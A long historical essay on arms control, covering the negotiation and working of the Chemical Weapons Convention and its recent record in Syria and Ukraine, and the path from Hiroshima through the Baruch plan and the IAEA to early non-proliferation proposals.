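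The behaviour of Japan and Italy supports deterrence as an explanation for restraint. Japan used gas repeatedly against China, which could not retaliate, but almost never against American forces, which could. The Protocol did not bind Japan in either case. Italy was bound by the Protocol when it used gas on Ethiopians, yet it did not use gas against the British. Deterrence is a less convincing explanation for Germany's restraint in the spring of 1945, when its government had little left to lose, but by then Germany had also lost control of the air and much of its ability to deliver gas. The legal ban may still have contributed, since armies that expected not to use gas spent less effort preparing for it.

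### Negotiating the ban on possession, 1968 to 1992

Chemical weapons joined the agenda of the Geneva disarmament conference on 15 August 1968, according to the FAS chronology of the talks, and negotiators took 24 years to finish a treaty. They dealt with germ weapons separately in a short 1972 convention without inspections, but the United States and Britain would not accept such a simple treaty for chemical weapons. Bernauer (1990) attributes the difference to military value in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide written for the UN's disarmament research institute. Germ weapons seemed too unpredictable for the battlefield, but armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly and thought them useful, so a government giving them up wanted to know that its rivals had done the same.

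The talks moved slowly for the first decade. At a summit in Moscow in 1974, the two superpowers agreed to work on a joint proposal, and their delegations met from 1976 to 1980 without producing a treaty. The conference set up a working group on chemical weapons in March 1980, and according to Bernauer, the negotiations sped up from then on.

The main dispute was over inspection. In 1983 the United States presented a paper on how instruments and resident inspectors could verify the destruction of stocks, and invited the other delegations to see a test plant at Tooele, Utah. Diplomats from 30 countries came, but the Soviet Union and all its Warsaw Pact allies except Romania declined. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a complete American draft treaty that banned the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and provided for on-site inspection.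 The Soviet Union dismissed the draft at once, but it became the basis of the "rolling text", a working document that the negotiators updated as they agreed on each point.

The Soviet position changed three years later, on 6 August 1987, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted mandatory challenge inspections. These would let one member demand an inspection of a suspected site in another, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union then invited the delegations to its chemical weapons base at Shikhany, where they viewed munitions in October. But the two superpowers were not yet disarming, and in December the United States resumed producing chemical weapons after an 18-year halt.

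Once both sides had accepted inspections in principle, governments had to find out whether they could accept them in practice. An inspection team might ask to enter a chemical company's plant, a command centre or a nuclear weapons store. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant to see whether inspectors could work without seriously disrupting business. The Soviet Union and other countries ran similar trials.

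Britain practised inspections at military sites. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), by a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes lessons from six exercises. In the early ones, officials made the inspectors bargain for every room, and the inspectors grew more suspicious, especially when a room they had fought to enter was empty. The British then tried a method they called random selective access. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, they let the inspectors choose any 20% of the bunkers and covered sensitive equipment before the team went in. Hiding chemical weapons in any bunker would have been risky because nobody could predict which ones the team would choose. The inspectors still never learned what the whole site contained. The method also worked in a building used for nuclear weapons work, which the hosts divided into about forty zones.

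This kind of sampling reduces the risk of cheating but does not eliminate it. If one bunker out of ten held illegal shells and the inspectors opened two at random, they would miss that bunker four times out of five. Cooper's examples assumed a cooperative host, and a government that was hiding weapons would have more reason to obstruct the inspectors.

On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed an accord to stop producing chemical weapons and cut each country's stock to 5,000 tonnes. The accord never entered into force, but before the wider treaty was ready, it committed the two largest possessors politically to destroying most of their stocks.

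The United States still wanted to keep 2% of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined, and to retain the right to retaliate. Many other governments thought this would allow a few states to remain armed. On 13 May 1991 Bush dropped both demands. He said the United States would renounce chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the convention took effect, and would destroy its whole stock within ten years. The United States had pressed the Soviet Union for years to accept inspections anywhere at any time, but it had decided that it wanted less inspection at home. Two months after Bush's announcement, it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a weaker form of challenge inspection that gave the host more time and more control over access.

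Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a full compromise text in March 1992. In June the chairman of the negotiating committee, the German diplomat Adolf Ritter von Wagner, issued a draft that kept the points already agreed and added his own compromises on the rest. The United States accepted it in July, and the conference completed the text that summer. Representatives of 130 countries signed the convention in Paris in January 1993.

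The convention then needed 65 ratifications to take effect. Moss records that Hungary's, the 65th, started a 180-day countdown to entry into force and prompted other governments to ratify quickly so they would not miss the first conference of members. The United States ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the deadline.

### How the Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, which avoids the problem that defeated the export ban in 1925. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic policing. Chlorine is therefore lawful in a waterworks but counts as a chemical weapon in a bomb. The definition also covers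 poisons not yet invented.

Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the Convention adds three lists, called schedules, that determine what members must report and what inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, including an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, the gas that killed the most people in the First World War. A chemical outside the schedules, such as chlorine, can still be a weapon.

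Each member must declare its chemical weapons, its past production plants and its relevant civilian factories. The OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that runs the Convention, routinely inspects sites to check these declarations. It monitors the destruction of weapons and visits civilian plants to confirm that they make what they have declared. The Convention also restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries outside it, which gives governments and their chemical companies a commercial reason to favour joining.

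Challenge inspections are for suspicions that the routine system cannot settle. Any member can request one at any place in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, but the OPCW's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state can use "managed access", covering equipment or limiting entry much as the British had practised, but must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared finding nothing, exposing their intelligence sources or prompting a request in return.

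Members with chemical weapons had until April 2007, ten years after the Convention entered into force, to destroy them, and could apply for up to five more years. The Convention allows police to use riot-control agents, which had held up American ratification of the Protocol, but prohibits armies from using them as a method of warfare.

### What moved governments to agree

Moss argues that political change inside the Soviet Union was the decisive influence, rather than the desire to compromise, which almost every delegation shared. The dates support this. Soviet diplomats stayed away from Tooele in 1983 and rejected the American draft in 1984, then accepted mandatory inspection in 1987, two years after Gorbachev came to power. Iraq was using gas throughout those years, so its attacks cannot easily explain why the Soviet position changed when it did. The attack on Halabja came seven months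 after the change, so it could not have been a cause.

Iraq's gas attacks still mattered, mainly toward the end. They directly prompted Reagan's speech and the Paris conference, and made it hard to argue that the Protocol was enough. The Gulf War of early 1991 probably added to the pressure. Soldiers from the American-led coalition had faced an enemy with chemical weapons and defeated it without needing any of their own. Ten weeks after the fighting stopped, Bush gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. It is hard to say whether he would have done so without the war, because the Soviet threat, the main reason for the American stockpile, was disappearing at the same time.

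Industry and inspection methods influenced what kind of treaty was possible. The American chemical industry had fought the Protocol in the 1920s, but this time industry associations helped to design the routine inspections, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to avoid public association with poison gas. The trial inspections gave defence ministries evidence that they could admit foreigners to secret sites without revealing everything there. Neither industry's help nor the trials would have produced a treaty while the Soviet Union refused inspections, but after 1987 both were needed to turn Soviet consent into rules that other governments would sign.

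These causes belong mostly to the 1980s and early 1990s. The memory of Ypres may have kept gas disreputable, but for decades that did not persuade the major powers to give up their stocks. The five years from Halabja to signature are therefore a better measure of how fast governments reacted than the 78 years from Ypres, although negotiators already had a rolling text when the Halabja attack happened.

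### The record since 1997

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, at a plant in Kentucky. With that, all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons declared by the Convention's members had been destroyed, according to the OPCW (2023). No international body had previously verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction. The work finished 11 years after the Convention's final deadline because destroying old munitions safely, by burning or neutralising them, was slow and expensive, and nearby residents often objected. The United States did meet a later target of 30 September 2023, as Israel National News reported. By then the Convention had 193 members, and four countries remained outside it.

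Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention because of a disaster. On 21 August 2013, during its civil war, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia helped to arrange an alternative, and Syria acceded on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. Syria could join this quickly because the treaty and its inspectorate already existed and because it faced an immediate military threat. Diplomats starting from nothing would first have had to agree on definitions, inspections and deadlines.

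After Syria joined the convention, it handed over its declared chemicals for destruction abroad, but government forces kept using chlorine in attacks until about April 2018. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They had raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The report also lists more than 100 undeclared places that may have been involved in the programme.

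The inspectors made their largest find only after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026, with help from the new authorities, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of them of the type used at Ghouta, UN News (2026) reported. France warned the Security Council that the discovery was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. In July the OPCW's council approved plans to destroy part of the stock, according to Newsday. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The inspectors had been right to doubt the old declaration for more than a decade, but they couldn't locate the weapons while the government was hiding them.

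In Ukraine, the chemical in dispute is CS, the riot-control agent that Britain had tried to exempt from the Protocol in 1970. OPCW laboratories first confirmed it in November 2024, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench, and confirmed it in further samples in February 2025. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (June 2025) covers an incident near the village of Mariivka. Two laboratories independently found CS or related chemicals in two grenades and in the soil and vegetation beside them. They also found a trace on the frame of a crashed drone.

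None of this established who had used it. *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, in Arms Control Today, reports that OPCW staff said their mandate for the February findings was to determine whether the grenades had come from the front line, not where they originated. On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, in which it blames Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in September 2024 and counts more than 14,000 uses of riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022. The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met OPCW technical standards, according to Fenbert (2026) in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, but this does not confirm that all 14,000 cases occurred.

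Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Its envoy dismissed the 79-page report, saying it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked that the OPCW's procedures be used to identify the perpetrators.

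## From Hiroshima to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1945 to 1957

### A commission within six months

Governments began discussing control of the atomic bomb within months of Hiroshima, whereas the League of Nations did not take up poison gas until more than five years after the attack at Ypres. The United Nations General Assembly created an atomic energy commission in its first resolution, passed on 24 January 1946, 171 days after the bomb fell.

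Some scientists had seen the danger and wanted talks before anyone used the bomb. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, which the agency commissioned. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, sharply opposed the idea, and nothing came of it. In June 1945 a group of physicists working on the bomb asked the American government to demonstrate it to other countries before using it on Japan, and to seek an agreement against its further use. They warned of an unlimited arms race but could not get their government to act.

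By the end of 1945, the two bombs had killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. That September Henry Stimson, the outgoing US secretary of war, advised President Harry Truman to approach Moscow directly about limiting the weapon. He feared that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust. Truman went through the United Nations instead. In November he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission. The Soviet Union agreed in December, on condition that the commission answer to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

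The commission's members were the eleven countries on the Security Council and Canada. Its mandate included inspection and the removal of atomic weapons from national arsenals. But the resolution only set up a place to negotiate, and no government had yet accepted any limit on what it could build.

### Ownership instead of inspection

Five consultants drafted the American plan for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. David Lilienthal, the head of a government power agency, led the group, and its most influential member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March 1946.

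The consultants started by trying to design an inspection system but decided that inspection alone would fail because reactors are dual use. A reactor that generates heat or power also produces plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. If a treaty let countries run reactors but forbade them to put the plutonium in weapons, only good faith and inspectors could prevent cheating. The consultants thought rivalry between countries would make cheating too tempting for inspectors to contain.

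The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, take over dangerous nuclear activities from national governments. The Authority would own or run the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive tracers, under licence.

This would make cheating much easier to recognise, because any uranium mine not run by the authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a mine a "red light". If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to find out what happened to the ore. The Chemical Weapons Convention later took nearly the opposite approach, judging chemicals by their intended purpose.

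The consultants also thought the authority should do its own research, eventually including work on explosives. They thought a body that only policed other people's work would soon know too little to spot new ways of cheating, and would struggle to recruit good scientists.

The plan would take years to carry out. The authority would have to begin with uranium and other raw materials, but the consultants left most of the later timetable to negotiation, including when the United States would give up its bombs. They expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years anyway. They also reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the existing bomb plants would still be on American soil. Soviet officials could read the same passage as describing the risk they were being asked to take.

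### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added punishment for violations. The consultants had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech given on 14 June, Baruch argued that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon and that earlier bans had failed because only promises supported them. He wanted fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such penalties, so he proposed removing the veto in atomic cases. He said a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year, which left little time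 for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. The commission would turn to international controls only after that.

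Either sequence would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have toured Soviet territory while the United States still had atomic bombs. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that the Soviet Union was relying on secrecy about the location of its factories to protect them from an American attack. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Americans were sending their soldiers home and counted on the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe.

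The American stockpile was tiny by later standards. Goldschmidt puts it at about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948. He points out that with so few it would have been almost impossible to hide a significant number, an advantage that disappeared as the arsenals grew.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Soviet position softened a little during the autumn. In October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Joseph Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies linked to the Security Council. The historian David Holloway describes these exchanges in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), using cables from Stalin's papers.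 By the end of the year, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

Baruch insisted on a vote anyway. On 30 December ten members approved a report based on his plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The two sides had still not settled who would own the plants or whether the ban or the controls would come first, and the Soviet Union could veto the whole scheme in the Security Council. Kihss (1946), in the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, was far too hopeful in reporting that the vote was a triumph for the American plan and that the veto was the only major point of difference. Baruch soon resigned, and the Department of Energy considers his plan to have been dead by early 1947.

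The Americans would probably have gained little by removing the veto. The commission recognised in its report that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence, in which case they could act without the Security Council's permission. But the proposal especially offended the Soviet Union, which had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations.

Governments were already preparing for the commission's failure. In July 1946 the US Congress passed a law that cut off exchanges of atomic information, even with Britain, a wartime partner. The United States, Britain and Canada arranged to buy almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The first Soviet reactor started up a few days before the vote, and in January 1947 Britain secretly decided to make its own bomb.

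One binding ban on possession did come quickly. Eighteen months after Hiroshima, in February 1947, Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania accepted peace treaties that forbade them to possess, make or test atomic weapons. Like the Versailles Treaty's ban on German poison gas, it applied only to defeated countries. Goldschmidt takes these clauses as proof that nobody still believed in a universal ban.

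### The Soviet offer of inspection

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko made a more detailed offer. An international commission would periodically inspect uranium mines and nuclear plants, which would stay under national ownership. Inspectors could enter the sites, weigh and analyse materials, check the accounts and carry out special investigations if they suspected a violation. The offer covered the Soviet Union too, but the ban on atomic weapons still had to take effect first.

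Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris the next day that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The Western delegations discussed the offer at only a few meetings. They were busy working out the details of the American plan, and spent many sessions on whether the authority should own uranium still in the ground. The Americans never considered putting the plan into effect without the Soviet Union.

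On 5 April 1948 the UN commission rejected the Soviet proposals by nine votes to two. Experts from Britain, Canada, China and France, including Goldschmidt, had written the case against them, arguing that periodic inspection could neither stop governments from diverting material nor detect secret plants, and that no country would renounce the bomb without assurance that others could not make it. Goldschmidt later admitted that the same arguments would have ruled out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which more than 120 countries had renounced the bomb by 1986.

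The UN commission reported on 17 May 1948 that it had reached a deadlock after more than 200 meetings. When the United States proposed suspending the commission's work, Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented Soviet Ukraine, complained to the Security Council that this would wreck the Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national arsenals.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was among the officials who had expected the Soviets to take as long as twenty years. The General Assembly replaced the atomic commission with a Disarmament Commission at the session that began in late 1951, and the old body formally ended in January 1952.

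### Was there a missed chance?

Stalin's bomb programme is the strongest evidence that no plan could have succeeded. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort and put Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, in charge. The work continued throughout the UN talks. Holloway concludes from the cables that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paid close attention to the Soviet position at the United Nations, but he does not conclude that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so they needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan.

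Two Soviet diplomats said much the same. In October 1946 A. A. Sobolev told an aide to Baruch that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. About forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Sobolev's remark comes from an American's record of a single conversation, and Gromyko was recalling the talks in old age, but both accounts fit what the Soviet government was doing then.

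In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to trade. An agreement would have stopped it from acquiring any, while American scientists would still have known how to make them. Stalin had good reason to wait until he had a bomb of his own. Building a weapon does not rule out bargaining it away, and the Soviet Union later agreed to destroy most of its chemical weapons.

The American side was not very flexible either. Its officials disagreed about the veto but did not consider concessions on the international authority or the order in which each side would give things up. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a Los Alamos retrospective, Oppenheimer called Baruch's plan a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. He also complained that the United States had relied on UN meetings instead of talking to Soviet leaders directly, and had preached openness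 while keeping its own secrets. Stimson had recommended a similar direct approach in September 1945. Fischer doubts that Stalin would have responded to one, but nobody tried. Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, interviewed by Summerscales, asks whether AI has now reached its own September 1945.

Goldschmidt suggests that the missed chance was an early non-proliferation treaty, with only two nuclear powers and a limited number of bombs between them. He wonders whether negotiations over the Soviet inspection offer might have produced one, though he does not think either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948. He concedes that the talks would probably not have finished before the Soviet test, and that Moscow may have made the offer because it was sure the West would refuse. His argument is weakest on Moscow's sincerity, since the offer still required the United States to disarm first. It's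 impossible to know how firm that condition was, because Western governments did not negotiate over it.

Abolition therefore seems to have been out of reach, while some limited agreement on inspection was unlikely but possible. Both sides knew what the bomb could do, and in 1946 both said publicly that they wanted to abolish it, whereas in the 1920s military experts had still argued that gas was no worse than other weapons. The obstacle was that Hiroshima had strengthened the case for control while also showing how valuable the bomb was. Stalin had seemed unimpressed in July 1945 when Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon. After Hiroshima, he was reportedly greatly shaken and told his scientists to catch up at all costs.

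### Eisenhower's offer

By the time Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, American policymakers thought it pointless to keep discussing nuclear disarmament, because nobody could any longer verify whether either side had hidden some of its bombs or the material for them. Britain had also tested a bomb in October 1952. But Stalin died in March 1953, and Eisenhower wanted a new approach.

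A panel chaired by Oppenheimer had advised the government to tell the public frankly how dangerous the arms race was becoming. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested what the Americans believed was a hydrogen bomb, a type of weapon hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. Eisenhower's speechwriter tried to turn the panel's advice into a speech, but the first drafts were entirely grim. Eisenhower then thought of something more hopeful to offer. American companies were also starting to worry that British and Canadian firms would take the market for civilian nuclear technology.

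On 8 December 1953, eight years and four months after Hiroshima, Eisenhower proposed what became known as Atoms for Peace. Countries that had uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) would contribute it to an international agency, which would store it safely and supply it for peaceful uses such as electricity. Eisenhower hoped that as the pool grew, the American and Soviet military stocks would shrink until neither country could destroy the other in a single blow. He said the scheme could begin without the suspicion that any complete system of worldwide inspection would arouse.

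The idea was a weak means of disarmament. The Soviet Union had little fissile material to spare, and no country had to contribute enough to limit its arsenal. Fischer calls the idea a technical fix that could not work until the two governments had decided to disarm.

Molotov raised a different objection, that spreading reactors would also spread material for bombs. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the spread of bomb material, the Americans could reply only that "ways could be found".

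Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had made much the same point in 1946, when they argued that national reactors under inspection would not be safe enough. American officials knew that promoting nuclear power made controlling it harder. While preparing for the final conference on the agency in 1956, John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace. He concluded that it shouldn't, because other suppliers would step in and worry less about weapons. This argument had some basis, since several countries were developing reactors by then, but it also gave the United States a reason to do what it already wanted to do.

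### Writing the Statute

At first the Soviet Union insisted that a promise to renounce nuclear weapons come before any agency. The United States handed over an outline of the agency's statute in March 1954 and announced on 1 May that it would go ahead with or without Soviet participation. That December the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea of an agency. In early 1955 the Americans began drafting the statute with a small group of allies and uranium producers that eventually numbered eight countries.

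On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind used in reactor fuel and bombs. It may have agreed partly because the agency was going to exist anyway, and a country outside it would have no say in its rules. The following month, scientists from both sides were among about 1,500 delegates at a UN conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Governments competed to release their secrets, and France even published the method for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

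The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the drafting group in February 1956. The group, now twelve countries, produced a text in eight weeks. Their hardest argument was over safeguards. The United States wanted inspectors to have access at all times to the places, records and people connected with safeguarded material. India, with some Soviet support, tried to weaken these powers, and France opposed safeguards on natural uranium.

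India's objection was partly about fairness. A country with its own uranium could avoid inspection, while one that asked for help would have to accept it. The draft also applied safeguards to later generations of material produced from the original supply, so India feared that accepting help once would leave its programme under inspection forever. India succeeded in limiting the agency's powers to what was relevant to the particular project. When the full conference met in New York in September, several developing countries compared the safeguards to colonialism. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha attacked a clause that let the agency require countries to deposit surplus plutonium with it, and France and Switzerland found a compromise.

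Thailand, apparently with American encouragement, proposed letting any state ask the agency to inspect that state's nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive, since they could not imagine a government choosing to be inspected. The conference accepted the clause, and it later became part of the legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The conference approved the Statute on 23 October 1956, and 70 states signed it three days later, according to *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957). Within days, Israel invaded Egypt, followed by Britain and France, and the Soviet Union crushed an uprising in Hungary. The Statute had been negotiated during a fairly calm period after Stalin's death and the Korean armistice, and the conference might have gone badly if it had been held a month later.

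The agency's statute entered into force in July 1957, less than four years after Eisenhower proposed the agency in his speech. About 70% of the twelve-year delay after Hiroshima came before that proposal, so the delay had less to do with slow drafting than with the failure of earlier, far more ambitious plans.

### Why the smaller bargain passed

Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, considers it most significant that the talks succeeded at all. They succeeded largely because the Statute required so little. Joining legally obliged a state only to pay its share of the agency's costs. It did not have to accept inspections unless it received the agency's help or asked for them. It could buy and sell reactors without involving the agency and could go on making nuclear weapons.

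The agency's own duty was also worded cautiously. Article II of the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's official law gazette, in 1974) requires it to ensure "so far as it is able" that its assistance does not serve a military purpose.

In return, states expected a great deal. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, had predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and Bhabha expected scientists to master fusion power within two decades. To poorer countries, nuclear energy seemed a quick way to become prosperous. States also expected the agency to control scarce uranium, which made seats on its governing board valuable. The countries that drafted the Statute gave permanent or regular seats to most of their group.

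The superpowers had their own reasons to join. Both were offering reactors to win friends in Asia and elsewhere, and the agency did not prevent this. The Soviet Union kept its veto over any punishment by the Security Council, the point on which Baruch had refused to compromise. Neither country was disarming, so they did not have to agree on who would disarm first. The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700.

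The 1946 plan had also become less practical. Summerscales notes that uranium turned out to be more abundant than experts had believed, so a single authority could no longer hope to control every mine. The new agency's role was acceptable to its members but much more limited than the consultants had thought necessary for safety.

The agreement was easiest for countries already making bombs, and it did nothing to stop others from starting. Days after the Statute was signed, France's humiliation at Suez led its prime minister, Guy Mollet, to press ahead with a French bomb. France also agreed to supply Israel with a reactor and the technology for extracting plutonium. France had helped draft the Statute, but membership did not oblige it to put these transfers under safeguards.

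### An agency with little to inspect

The IAEA opened in Vienna in October 1957 with 54 members. Its 1958 programme had a regular budget of just under $3.5 million and concentrated on training, nuclear safety and the use of radioactive materials in medicine and farming. Members offered 140 fellowships that year. Most of this work, though useful, had little to do with preventing the spread of weapons.

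The agency had little nuclear material to safeguard because countries obtained hardly any through it. The United States, the agency's main sponsor, preferred to supply other countries directly, so that Congress could choose who received American uranium and on what terms. By the end of 1959, the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Nuclear power also developed more slowly than expected, which reduced demand for fuel.

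Another setback came in 1958, when the United States agreed to let EURATOM, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, inspect American-supplied material itself. The IAEA thus lost the chance to inspect some of the largest civilian programmes. Its first director general, the former American congressman Sterling Cole, fought the decision unsuccessfully.

Even hiring inspectors was contentious. East and West quarrelled over almost everything that came before the agency's governing board, and the Soviet Union resented having an American in charge. The board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division, although the members had already approved the division's creation.

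Eisenhower's pool of nuclear material never came into being. The United States had pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Apart from minute quantities, none of the pledged material reached Vienna, and the agency built no storehouse and recruited no guards.

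## From the IAEA to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958 to 1970

### Ireland's proposal, 1958 to 1961

The IAEA, which opened in Vienna in 1957, could not stop a country from building a bomb with its own uranium. Ireland, which had no nuclear industry and did not seek nuclear weapons, was the first country to propose a treaty to prevent this. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the idea at the UN General Assembly in September 1958, 13 years after Hiroshima, and submitted a draft resolution the next month.

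In the *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (1958), Aiken argued that the danger would grow much faster than the number of nuclear states. The existing nuclear powers had large cities and a great deal to lose, but as bombs became simpler and cheaper, they would pass to states with less to lose and eventually to revolutionary groups. A small country that used "one obsolete, Hiroshima-type bomb" to settle a local quarrel could set off a world war.

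Aiken tried to answer four objections to his plan. Some governments would say it divided the world into nuclear "haves" and "have nots", but he saw no loss of sovereignty in giving up a right voluntarily. Others would say it weakened alliances, but no nuclear power had yet handed its weapons to an ally. Others would say a halt to nuclear testing would make the plan unnecessary, but a country could stockpile bombs without testing them. Aiken conceded most on verification, admitting that nobody could reliably detect a secret transfer of a bomb. He could reply only that no government would gain enough from one to risk exposure. Disputes over equality, alliances and verification took up most of the next ten years.

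The proposal met so much opposition that Aiken withdrew it and asked for a vote on one paragraph, which recognised that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous. He told the Irish parliament that it passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959). According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the Soviet bloc voted in favour and Western-aligned countries abstained.

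The West hesitated because of NATO. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the alliance agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe for its members' forces to use in a war. The warheads were to stay in American custody until the president released them, but Washington was considering closer forms of sharing. When the United States later considered supporting an Irish resolution, Durbrow, an American diplomat at NATO, cabled that the allies thought it basically contradicted the alliance's defence plans, and he advised delay.

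Aiken raised the subject again every year. The resolutions of 1959 and 1960 referred to temporary or voluntary measures. John F. Kennedy's administration, which took office in 1961, was more willing to overrule its allies, and the Irish delegation worded its next text to avoid the question of sharing nuclear weapons within alliances. The General Assembly adopted that text unanimously on 4 December 1961, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*. The resolution called for an agreement in which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any. It was not binding, and the treaty took another six and a half years.

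### Fallout, Cuba and the Chinese test

The disaster that most concerned delegates in 1958 was fallout from nuclear tests. On 1 March 1954 the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

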